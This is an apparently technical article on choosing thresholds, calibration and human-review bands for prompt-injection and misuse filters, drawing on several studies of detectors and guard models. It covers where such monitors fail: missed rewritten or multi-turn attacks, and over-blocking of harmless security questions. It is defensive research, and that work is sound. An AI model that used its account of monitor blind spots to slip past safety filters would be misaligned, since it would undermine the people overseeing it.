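F1 is twice the number of attacks flagged, divided by the sum of all inputs flagged and all attacks. Flagging one more input with attack probability p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the filter can reach.

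Maximizing F1 gives a threshold of 0.49 for a filter whose best F1 is 0.98, which weights misses and false alarms about equally. If the best F1 is 0.20, the threshold is 0.10, which weights a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm. The weighting depends on how good the filter is and on the share of attacks in the validation set, not on the harm that either error does. F1 itself changes with that share, from 0.94 on a balanced set to 0.15 in the service for the example filter.

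The threshold with the highest F1 can also be nearly arbitrary. Shire and Kim trained the DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random seed, and searched for the best threshold on validation data each time. The best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, but the five detectors had almost the same F1. Few inputs scored in the middle, so moving the threshold across that range changed hardly any decisions. For DistilBERT, the thresholds ranged from 0.112 to 0.664.

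Calibration would not have removed this spread. The fitted temperature was close to 2 in every run, and a temperature of 2 would move thresholds of 0.01 and 0.904 to roughly 0.09 and 0.75. The choice between these thresholds makes little difference on familiar inputs. But unfamiliar inputs may well score between them, and whether the filter blocks those inputs would then depend on the random seed.

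### Is a bad operating point a calibration fault?

Akinrele and Gowda largely blame calibration when a filter ranks inputs well but performs badly at its threshold. They compared several kinds of prompt-injection detector on one test set from the same sources as the training data and three from other sources, and found that detectors with a respectable AUROC often performed very poorly at low false-positive rates. They acknowledge that they did not measure calibration with reliability diagrams or ECE.

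Akinrele and Gowda's results at low false-positive rates cannot support that explanation. They read these figures off the ROC curve of each test set, which amounts to choosing the ideal threshold for that set after seeing its labels. The figures therefore depend only on how the prompts are ranked, and adjusting the scores without changing their order would not affect them. On a test set whose benign prompts contain words typical of attacks, a detector built on text embeddings caught 1.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is hardly better than flagging inputs at random, and it means the highest-scoring benign prompts score above nearly all the attacks.

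Other figures in the same study fit a calibration problem better. Akinrele and Gowda also chose one threshold per detector on validation data and kept it for the other test sets. On the largest of these, a set of 3,986 prompts, the RoBERTa classifier ranked inputs better than the embedding detector but did worse at the threshold it had carried over:

| | RoBERTa | Embedding detector |
|---|---|---|
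| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Attacks caught at 1% FPR | 10% | 6% |
| Attacks caught at 5% FPR | 31% | 24% |
| Macro-F1 at the carried-over threshold | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign inputs. RoBERTa's ranking contained more information, but its threshold was in the wrong place for the new prompts. An operator could fix this by moving the threshold or by recalibrating on labelled prompts from the new source. A temperature fitted on the old validation data would not help, because the threshold chosen on those data would scale along with the scores.

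Shire and Kim tested the calibration explanation directly. They collected 1,472 "hard-benign" prompts, which discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour without trying to manipulate the model. They took 872 of these from public collections of prompts and conversations and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks as closely as possible. They then fitted a temperature to each detector on the validation data:

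| | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 2.02 | 1.82 |
| ECE before scaling | 1.14% | 1.14% |
| ECE after scaling | 0.52% | 0.49% |
| Hard-benign FPR before scaling | 38% | 47% |
| Hard-benign FPR after scaling | 38% | 47% |

Temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE but left over-blocking unchanged. As they note, it could not have changed the false-positive rate, because they measured that rate at a threshold of 0.5 and temperature scaling doesn't move scores across 0.5.

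Shire and Kim's search over thresholds is better evidence, because moving the threshold can achieve anything that a temperature, a Platt curve or any other increasing adjustment can. If no threshold works, no such adjustment will either. They looked for a threshold that kept F1 on the ordinary test set at 0.95 or higher and flagged at most 10% of the hard-benign prompts from public collections, and found none in any of the five training runs. With F1 held at 0.95, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 23% for DeBERTa and 28% for DistilBERT, and it was 24% for a simpler detector based on word frequencies.

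The search may have missed some thresholds. It ran over raw scores from 0 to 1, apparently in steps of 0.002, which skips everything between 0.998 and 1, where many of an overconfident filter's scores fall. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the hard-benign prompts a score of at least 0.9. A search over logits would show whether the original search missed any thresholds.

The two limits are also choices, and an operator with different priorities could find a usable threshold. When Shire and Kim chose thresholds using the hard-benign labels, DistilBERT could reach a 5% false-positive rate on the whole hard-benign set, but it then caught only 79% of attacks. DeBERTa could not reach 5% while catching half of the attacks.

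Over-blocking can be a ranking failure even when a detector's AUROC is high. If a benign question about system prompts scores 0.95 and some real injections score less, the detector has ranked those inputs in the wrong order. Such errors barely lower an AUROC measured on ordinary benign prompts, because few of those prompts resemble the hard ones. Shire and Kim rule out a ranking failure because both detectors have an AUROC above 0.997, but that figure comes from the ordinary test set. The budget rule works well on ordinary prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa caught 98% of injections and DistilBERT caught 96%.

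However, a small share of hard-benign requests is enough to exceed the false-positive budget. DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts and 31% of hard-benign prompts from public collections. If one in 50 benign requests were hard-benign, the overall false-positive rate would rise to 1.8%.

Only changing the filter itself can correct the order of its scores. Shire and Kim retrained both detectors with 419 extra benign prompts containing security language. The DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of the added prompts rather than the difference between discussing an attack and making one.

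### Guarantees on false alarms

The plain budget rule gives no guarantee, because the threshold comes from a limited sample. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn past scores into error limits, adds one. Bista and colleagues apply it to a set of n benign inputs that played no part in training. For a new input x with score s(x), they compute

p-value = (1 + number of benign scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

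and flag the input if the p-value is at most α. This p-value is not the probability that x is an attack. It measures how unusual the score would be for a benign input. If new benign inputs are exchangeable with those in the sample, meaning that they could have been swapped without anyone being able to tell, the chance of flagging a benign input is at most α. The formula also sets a minimum sample size, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A budget of 1% needs at least 99 benign inputs, and with fewer the filter never flags anything.

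The guarantee holds on average over the samples the operator might have drawn. With the 2,000 legitimate emails that Bista and colleagues used, a threshold set for a 1% budget could easily have a true rate from 0.6% to 1.5%, even with no ties among the scores. An operator who needs more certainty has to draw a larger sample or aim below the budget.

In their test, the conformal rule kept all three classifiers under the 1% target:

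| | FPR, ordinary threshold | FPR, conformal | Recall, ordinary threshold | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The rule does not improve the ranking, so the lower false-positive rates came with lower recall. Recall fell most for GPT-4o because it gave so few different scores that no threshold produced a false-positive rate close to 1%, and the best the rule could do was 0.1%. Bista and colleagues also had GPT-4o score each email three times with some randomness and averaged the results, which raised the number of different scores to 105. With these finer scores, recall rose to 73% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

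*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) applies the idea to guard models. Its method, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, sets a separate threshold for each prompt by comparing the prompt's score with those of its paraphrases. If a benign prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, the prompt is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of their scores, so flagging it only when it ranks near the top keeps the false-positive rate at or below a chosen level. The guarantee holds for any number of prompts and any guard, even one whose inner workings the operator cannot see.

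Punjabi tested Granite Guardian, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service on paraphrases of 150 benign prompts from two collections designed to provoke false alarms. At their default thresholds, the guards rejected 5–92% of the paraphrases. The method brought the false-positive rate to 11–23%, but detection on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

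Four of the five guards ended up catching only 10% to 14% of the harmful requests, hardly more than the share of difficult benign prompts they still flagged. The fifth, Llama Guard 4, still caught 42%. Punjabi reports the same pattern for Llama Guard 3 and NemoGuard, and proposes using the method to identify which guards have learned to score paraphrases alike. Part of the loss may come from comparing each request with its paraphrases, because paraphrases of a harmful request are usually harmful too, so its high score no longer stands out.

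The guarantee also requires real paraphrases to be exchangeable with the original prompts, and Punjabi's data raise some doubt about that. If they were exchangeable, a benign prompt's score would be equally likely to take any rank among its paraphrases' scores. For all five guards, the ranks were clearly unevenly distributed. Tied scores could explain some of this, but so could systematic differences between the original prompts and their paraphrases, in which case the guaranteed limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

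## How are the safe, uncertain and attack bands set?

A filter with one threshold must allow or block every input, including those it cannot classify reliably. A second threshold creates an uncertain band between the two. The filter allows inputs that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person or a slower, better model for review.

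### Three costs, two cut-offs

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for placing the cut-offs when a pattern recogniser may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class form. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the classifier should answer "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 1 − c, answer "negative" when it is below c, and decline in between.

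A safety filter needs a version with unequal costs. Let C_FP again be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let R be the cost of a review. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. For an input with probability p of being an attack, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | p·C_FN |
| Review | R |
| Block | (1 − p)·C_FP |

Review is cheaper than allowing if p·C_FN > R, and cheaper than blocking if (1 − p)·C_FP > R. The two cut-offs follow directly:

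allow below R / C_FN

block above 1 − R / C_FP

With losses of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review, the filter should allow requests that score below 0.005, block those above 0.5 and send the rest to review. Without a reviewer, the single threshold would be 0.0099. The reviewer takes over some requests that the filter would have allowed (0.005 to 0.0099) and many that it would have blocked (0.0099 to 0.5).

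The uncertain band exists only if the lower cut-off is below the upper one, which requires

R < C_FP·C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the expected cost of the hardest automatic decision, which is at the single threshold, where allowing and blocking have the same expected cost. Here it is 0.99, so a review has to cost slightly less than a false alarm. If misses and false alarms cost the same, as in Chow's version, a review has to cost less than half as much as an error.

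An invented day in the example service shows where the savings come from. The scores are calibrated, and 100 of the 100,000 requests are attacks:

| Score | Requests | Attacks | Best action without review | Its cost | Cost of reviewing them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90,000 | 9 | Allow | 900 | 45,000 |
| 0.001 | 8,000 | 8 | Allow | 800 | 4,000 |
| 0.008 | 1,500 | 12 | Allow | 1,200 | 750 |
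| 0.04 | 400 | 16 | Block | 384 | 200 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 15 | Block | 35 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 40 | Block | 10 | 25 |

Without a reviewer, the day's total cost is 3,329, from 29 misses and 429 false alarms. Reviewing the three middle groups takes 1,950 reviews and lowers the total to 2,685, with 17 misses and 10 false alarms. Most of the misses remain because those attacks score too low for the filter to send them to review.

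The operator could have predicted the 17 misses without any labels by adding up the scores of the allowed requests. Chow likewise notes that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected inputs varies. Both calculations depend on accurate probabilities.

However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that when c is 0.2, the classifier only has to determine whether a probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, a filter's scores only have to be accurate near the two cut-offs, though accuracy is hard to check near a cut-off as low as 0.005.

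*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody knows the exact probabilities Chow's rule requires. It describes one alternative, which is to choose the two points on the ROC curve that minimise total cost. The ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false-positive rate. In theory this method gives the same result as Chow's rule, but in practice it needs a labelled sample instead of calibrated scores. The sample's mix of attacks and benign inputs must match the traffic, or the operator must reweight it to match.

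### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Real reviewers make both kinds of error. Let a be the share of benign inputs that the reviewer wrongly blocks and m the share of attacks that the reviewer lets through. A review then costs, on average,

R + (1 − p)·a·C_FP + p·m·C_FN

Comparing this with the costs of allowing and blocking gives two new cut-offs:

allow below (R + a·C_FP) / ((1 − m)·C_FN + a·C_FP)

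block above ((1 − a)·C_FP − R) / (m·C_FN + (1 − a)·C_FP)

With a = m = 0 they reduce to the earlier pair. For costs of 1, 100 and 0.5, the cut-offs depend on the reviewer as follows:

| Benign inputs wrongly blocked (a) | Attacks let through (m) | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.0051 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.0056 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.0061 | 0.041 |
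| 45% | 1% | 0.0096 | 0.032 |

If a reviewer misses 1% of attacks, the upper cut-off halves. At a score of 0.5, half the inputs are attacks, so the misses add 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5 to the cost of each review, which doubles it. The reviewer's false alarms also raise the lower cut-off, because any benign input sent to review might be wrongly flagged as an attack.

In the last row, the band runs only from about 0.010 to 0.032. The general condition for a band to exist explains why it is so narrow:

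R < (1 − a − m)·C_FP·C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN)

For that reviewer, the limit on R is 0.535, barely above its actual value of 0.5. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 49% of benign inputs instead of 45%, no score would justify a review.

None of the six groups in the invented day falls between 0.010 and 0.032, so this reviewer would have nothing useful to do. If the operator kept the cut-offs for a perfect reviewer, the day would cost about 3,586, more than the 3,329 it costs with no reviewer.

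Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two cut-offs on the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cut-off, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. Medical Algorithms' *Testing and test treatment thresholds* assumes that the test does the patient no harm, so its lower cut-off equals the lower cut-off above with R = 0.

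Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that these formulas lead to too little medical testing when the test gives a graded result, because they treat its error rates as fixed. The best cut-off for the test result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. The same applies to a reviewing model that returns a score instead of a verdict.

For example, suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and the errors of the filter and the reviewer are independent within each class. After review, blocking is worthwhile if the odds of an attack exceed 1 to 100. A request scored 0.005 by the filter starts at odds of 1 to 199, so the reviewer should block it only on evidence at least twice as likely to come from an attack as from a benign request. A request scored 0.30 starts at odds of 3 to 7, so the reviewer should release it only on evidence at least 43 times as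 likely to come from a benign request as from an attack. The reviewer's cut-off should therefore depend on the filter's score, because a fixed cut-off ignores that information.

### When the number of reviews is fixed

A team of human reviewers costs about the same whether it is busy or idle, but it can handle only a limited number of cases a day. The operator therefore has to choose which inputs are most worth reviewing, and the number of available reviews sets the width of the uncertain band.

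Calibrated scores limit the workload. If the lower cut-off is 0.005 and the service receives 100 attacks a day, at most 100 / 0.005 = 20,000 requests a day can score above it, compared with 2,000 on the invented day.

With a perfect reviewer, a review saves the cost of the automatic decision it replaces, p·C_FN below the single threshold of 0.0099 and (1 − p)·C_FP above it. In the invented day, the saving per review is:

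| Score | Saving per review | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 400 |
| 0.008 | 0.80 | 1,500 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 8,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 90,000 |

An operator with 400 reviews a day should use them all on the requests that score 0.04. With 1,900 reviews, the uncertain band extends down to 0.008, and with 1,950 it also extends up to 0.30. Setting the band by capacity gives the same result as raising R in the cost formulas until the number of inputs between the cut-offs matches the capacity. As capacity shrinks, the band narrows towards the single threshold of 0.0099 rather than 0.5. If the queue fills up during the day, the filter can use that threshold for the remaining requests.

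Researchers in selective classification usually choose which inputs to review differently. A selective classifier answers only when it is confident enough, and researchers judge it by its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its error rate on those inputs. With two classes, the least confident inputs are those that score closest to 0.5. In the invented day, an operator who had 100 reviews and started with the least confident inputs would use them on the groups that score 0.30 and 0.80, which saves 45. Using them on requests that score 0.04 would save 96. The requests that score 0.008 would come after all of these, because the filter is 99.2% confident that each is benign, yet they account for 450 of the 644 that the full band saves.

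In *From Detection to Decision*, eBay researchers Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) consider this framework insufficient for security because misses and false alarms have different costs and the reviewer can make mistakes. An operator who can't estimate the costs can use a method from *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, which replaces them with two limits on how much the classifier may reject.

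### What a temperature does to a band

Each edge of a band converts between raw and calibrated scores the same way as a single cut-off. At T = 2, an uncertain band from 0.1 to 0.9 on the calibrated scale corresponds to 0.012 to 0.988 on the raw scale.

If the operator instead applies the cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 to the raw scores, the uncertain band covers only calibrated probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75. The filter then allows some requests with almost a 25% chance of being attacks and blocks others with almost a 25% chance of being benign. With a cost-based lower cut-off of 0.005, the same mistake allows requests with up to a 6.6% chance of being attacks.

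Calibration can also overload the reviewers. If the operator scales the scores with T = 2 but leaves the cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9, every input with a raw score between 0.012 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 0.988 moves into the uncertain band. The cut-offs now match the probabilities the operator intended, but the review queue may be several times as long.

Temperature does not change which inputs are reviewed if the operator reviews a fixed number of them, starting with those whose scores are closest to 0.5. A score's distance from 0.5 depends only on the absolute value of its logit, and dividing all logits by the same temperature keeps their absolute values in the same order.

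But the order can change if the operator reviews the inputs with the largest savings first. Take two inputs with logits of −6 and 1 and a cost ratio of 100. At T = 1, reviewing the first saves 0.25 and reviewing the second saves 0.27. At T = 2, the savings are 0.95 and 0.38, so the first input moves ahead. An operator with unequal costs therefore needs calibrated scores even when capacity is fixed.

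### The Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested a three-band filter at Google DeepMind. A probe uses the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to score each prompt for misuse in cyberattacks. If the score is very low or very high, the filter uses the probe's classification. Otherwise, a language model classifies the prompt. The work informed the probes that Google later deployed in Gemini.

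The main candidate for the second stage was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, with a prompt asking it to detect misuse. Used alone, the probe and Flash had different strengths:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
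| Misses: short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses: attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses: attacks rewritten by a model | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted error gives each false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of each miss rate, and gives false alarms on security questions much less weight. A single miss still counts far more than a single false alarm on an ordinary prompt, because the weights apply to rates and benign prompts are far more common than attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a tenfold weight on the false-positive rate means that one miss counts as much as 100 false alarms.

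Kramár and colleagues first tried a symmetric band around the probe's own threshold, then let the two cut-offs move independently. To find the best pair, their method starts by sending every labelled validation prompt to the language model. It then gives the probe more and more prompts to classify, working inwards from the lowest and highest scores. At each step it picks the end where avoiding a call to the language model adds the least error.

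This is the fixed-capacity rule with measured errors in place of calculated ones, so it doesn't need calibrated scores. For some budgets, the best policy would choose at random between two pairs of cut-offs. Kramár and colleagues warn against randomising in a misuse filter, because an attacker could resend a prompt until it got through by chance. The pair with the lowest error never needs randomisation.

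The combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report that the setting with the lowest error sent 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The savings are large on either figure. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models, and the combination beat Flash even at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost.

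Sending more prompts to Flash beyond the best setting made the error rise again, because Flash misjudges some prompts that the probe gets right, such as harmless security questions.

The gain in accuracy is much less certain than the cost saving. The 95% confidence intervals overlap at most settings, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about ranking the methods. Most of the uncertainty comes from the probe. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, but another 100 runs could produce a noticeably better or worse one. They also plotted the results by trying a range of cut-offs and measuring the errors on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one quantity, but it probably makes the best setting look slightly better than it is.

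### The eBay study

Lan and colleagues tested the three-band design on prompt injections, with much less encouraging results. They compared three first-stage filters, which they call gates: Meta's two Llama Prompt Guard 2 models, with 22 and 86 million parameters, and Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev returns structured decisions with probabilities instead of free text, and TypeSafe trains it specifically for calibrated decisions. GPT-5.5 was the reviewer and had to state a probability of attack.

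The test set contained 47,611 inputs from four sources:

| Source | Content | Benign | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions planted in outside content | 53 | 36,075 |
| PIDS-Bench | Shire and Kim's benchmark | 5,488 | 5,380 |
| TensorTrust | Attacks that people wrote for an online game | 0 | 526 |
| NotInject | Harmless prompts with typical attack words | 89 | 0 |

Lan and colleagues kept this set apart from all tuning. They chose the prompts using one set of inputs, fitted the gates' temperatures and bands on 2,000 others, and fitted the reviewer's temperature on another 1,000. They then froze everything before the final run, so neither a changed setting nor tuning on the test labels can explain the results.

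Before any review, the four models performed as follows:

| | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | Miss rate at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 8.4% | 17.1% | 13.0% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 64.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.757 | 1.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.714 | 0.9% | 90.8% | 14.3% |

The 86M model caught 97.5% of attacks at the same false-positive rate on Meta's private benchmark. Part of the difference probably comes from Meta's labelling rule, which covers only explicit attempts to override a model's instructions. Meta dropped its "injection" label because it found it too broad to be useful. BIPIA supplies 86% of the attacks in this test, and an instruction planted in an email or web page can steer a model without telling it to ignore anything.

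Temperature scaling made the Prompt Guard scores much less extreme, but they were still poor:

| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Missed attacks at 0.5 | Their mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, raw | 0.821 | 0.817 | 5.06 | 39,119 | 0.011 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, scaled | 0.571 | 0.439 | 1.10 | 39,119 | 0.287 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M, raw | 0.801 | 0.794 | 4.63 | 38,135 | 0.017 |
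| Prompt Guard 2 22M, scaled | 0.607 | 0.495 | 1.26 | 38,135 | 0.234 |
| Jev | 0.541 | 0.440 | 1.43 | 27,231 | 0.163 |
| GPT-5.5, raw | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.66 | 7,163 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.5, scaled | 0.269 | 0.165 | 0.55 | 7,163 | 0.131 |

After temperature scaling, the 86M model missed the same 39,119 attacks as before. Their mean score rose from 0.011 to 0.287, which requires a temperature of about 5 or more, but none crossed 0.5.

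A filter that scored every input 0.5 would have an ECE of 0.38, a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69 on this test set. Jev and both scaled Prompt Guards did worse on all three measures. One reason is that 88% of the inputs are attacks, so any filter that gives most inputs low scores looks badly calibrated. Lan and colleagues say the pooled figures describe this mixture of inputs, not real traffic.

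Using one temperature for all sources improved the 86M model's calibration on some and worsened it on others. Its ECE fell from 0.319 to 0.118 on PIDS-Bench, the only source with large numbers of both classes, and from 0.984 to a still very high 0.713 on BIPIA. But it rose from 0.070 to 0.295 on NotInject, where every input is benign and low scores were right, and from 0.179 to 0.342 on TensorTrust, where every input is an attack and most of the high scores were right.

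Jev's special training gave it no consistent advantage in calibration over the scaled 86M model. Jev had a slightly lower ECE, almost the same Brier score and a higher log loss. The comparison is uneven because Lan and colleagues fitted the Prompt Guard temperatures to labelled data from the same sources but used Jev's probabilities without scaling them. They acknowledge that scaling Jev would show whether its scores can be corrected. They also tried only one wording of the question for Jev.

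They then sent more and more inputs to the reviewer, starting with those each gate was least certain about, until the whole system missed at most 1% of attacks:

| Gate | Inputs sent to review | System miss rate | System FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 91.89% | 0.998% | 40.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 92.45% | 0.998% | 43.7% |
| Jev | 92.55% | 0.943% | 45.8% |

Every gate had to pass more than 91.8% of the inputs on to GPT-5.5, so the gates saved almost no time. The combined system averaged 3.7 seconds per input, compared with 3.9 seconds for GPT-5.5 alone and 44 milliseconds for the 86M model. Lan and colleagues used the test labels to find these crossing points, so an operator could not have known in advance where to put the cut-offs.

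The raw and scaled versions of each Prompt Guard gave identical curves because temperature scaling keeps inputs in the same order of uncertainty. At each point on the curves, the same inputs went to review and the rest got the same automatic decisions, so calibration could not have helped in this test, however good it was.

Most of the false alarms came from the reviewer. At a cut-off of 0.5, the 86M model flags 10.0% of all benign inputs, so it can account for at most 10 of the 40.6 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the reviewer caused at least 29 of the 43.7 points with the 22M model and at least 41 of the 45.8 with Jev.

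Lan and colleagues set the reviewer's cut-off mainly to avoid missing attacks. It blocked every attack in its calibration data, but also 98.6% of the benign inputs. The cut-off was 0.0527 on the scaled score at a temperature of 1.59, which converts to a raw score of 0.01. The system therefore blocked any reviewed input for which GPT-5.5 output an attack probability of 1% or higher.

The totals are also consistent with a reviewer that blocked almost everything sent to it. With the 86M model as the gate, the system allowed about 3,770 inputs, and the gate decided about 3,860 without review. The two numbers are similarly close for the other gates. If the reviewer did block nearly everything, the curves mainly show how many inputs each gate can allow before it lets through 1% of the attacks.

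The formula for imperfect reviewers predicts this problem. Lan and colleagues use the same illustrative costs of 1, 100 and 0.5. With a = 0.986 and m = 0, a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.014, so at a cost of 0.5 there should be no uncertain band. At the crossing points, the three systems cost between 1.35 and 1.39 per input. Blocking everything would have cost 0.12 per input, because only 12% of the inputs were benign.

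A less aggressive reviewer would have made a review band worthwhile. At a cut-off of 0.5, GPT-5.5 wrongly blocked 13.0% of the benign inputs and missed 17.1% of the attacks. With those error rates, it is worth reviewing inputs that score between about 0.008 and 0.021. However, that reviewer could have brought the miss rate down to 1% only if the gates had caught most of the attacks themselves.

Lan and colleagues draw no conclusion from differences of under one percentage point between the gates, because they report no confidence intervals and some of the test inputs are altered versions of others. The share of inputs sent to review also depends on the unusual mixture of attacks and benign inputs. With the 86M model, at least 91% of the attacks went to review, but the share of benign inputs sent there could have been anywhere from 31% to 100%. In a service where almost every request is benign,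 the share of benign requests sent to review would determine the reviewers' workload.

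## What happens when the traffic or the attacks change?

A temperature is fitted to how often the filter was wrong on one calibration set, and a threshold is chosen from one sample of scores. Neither is guaranteed to work on inputs that differ from those samples, a difference statisticians call distribution shift. For example, if attackers adopt a technique that the filter scores like an ordinary request, a larger share of the inputs with low logits will be attacks, but the formula will still give those logits the same low probabilities.

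### Three kinds of change

Traffic can change in its share of attacks or in the kinds of attack and benign request it contains. The table shows how the example service's filter and threshold perform on three altered days. On the first, there are ten times as many attacks as usual. On the second, half the attacks are of a new kind, and the filter catches only 20% of those. On the third, 5% of benign requests are of a new kind, and the filter flags 20% of those.

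| | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original day | 10 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Ten times as many attacks | 100 | 990 | 1,890 |
| New kind of attack | 45 | 999 | 1,054 |
| New kind of benign request | 10 | 1,948 | 2,038 |

When attacks of the same kinds become more common, the miss rate stays at 10% and the false-positive rate at 1%. Only the probabilities become wrong, and the base-rate correction fixes them. A new kind of attack raises the miss rate to 45%, but a threshold set on benign scores still meets its false-alarm budget. A new kind of benign request nearly doubles the false-positive rate and doesn't change the miss rate.

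Without labels, the operator sees only the last column. The new attack lowers the number of blocked requests by 35, which is about as much as it normally varies from day to day. The other two changes look alike in that column, but a cost-based threshold on the old scores should fall if there are more attacks and rise if more harmless requests get high scores.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) stresses that different shifts need different corrections. Under label shift, only the mix of classes changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of attack for any given input does not, so an operator can give more weight to the calibration inputs that resemble the new traffic. That works only if the calibration set covers every kind of input in the new traffic, so it fails for a new kind of attack, which has no calibration examples to reweight.

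### Calibration under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on images, text and advertising data. They fitted temperatures on unaltered images and then distorted the test images in 16 ways, at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undistorted images and under weak distortion. The ECE rose markedly as the distortion grew, but temperature scaling was still better than no correction.

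Ovadia and colleagues also tested a two-class task, predicting clicks on advertisements. When they simulated change by replacing some of the input features with random values, the temperature-scaled model had a worse Brier score than the unscaled one. Temperature scaling doesn't change how a two-class model ranks examples, so all of the extra error was calibration error. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks was the most robust method overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

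Later methods have not solved the problem. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Methods designed for shift did not necessarily do much better than simpler ones. Averaging the predictions of several networks helped again, as did adding a few unrelated images to the calibration set. However, better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar images. Adding unrelated examples may not suit a safety filter, because low confidence is appropriate for an image that has no correct class, whereas an unfamiliar request to a chat service is still almost certainly benign.

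Language models show the same weakness. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that scaling removed only part of Mistral-7B's overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

A change in traffic or attacks can also worsen a filter's ranking of prompts, which temperature scaling cannot fix. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train and test probes that detect malicious prompts. With probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, because their scales can differ.

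Fomin attributes the gap to shortcuts. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a probe can often classify a prompt correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. A calibration set drawn from the same datasets contains the same clues, so it would make the probe's confidence look justified.

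### Three detectors with frozen thresholds

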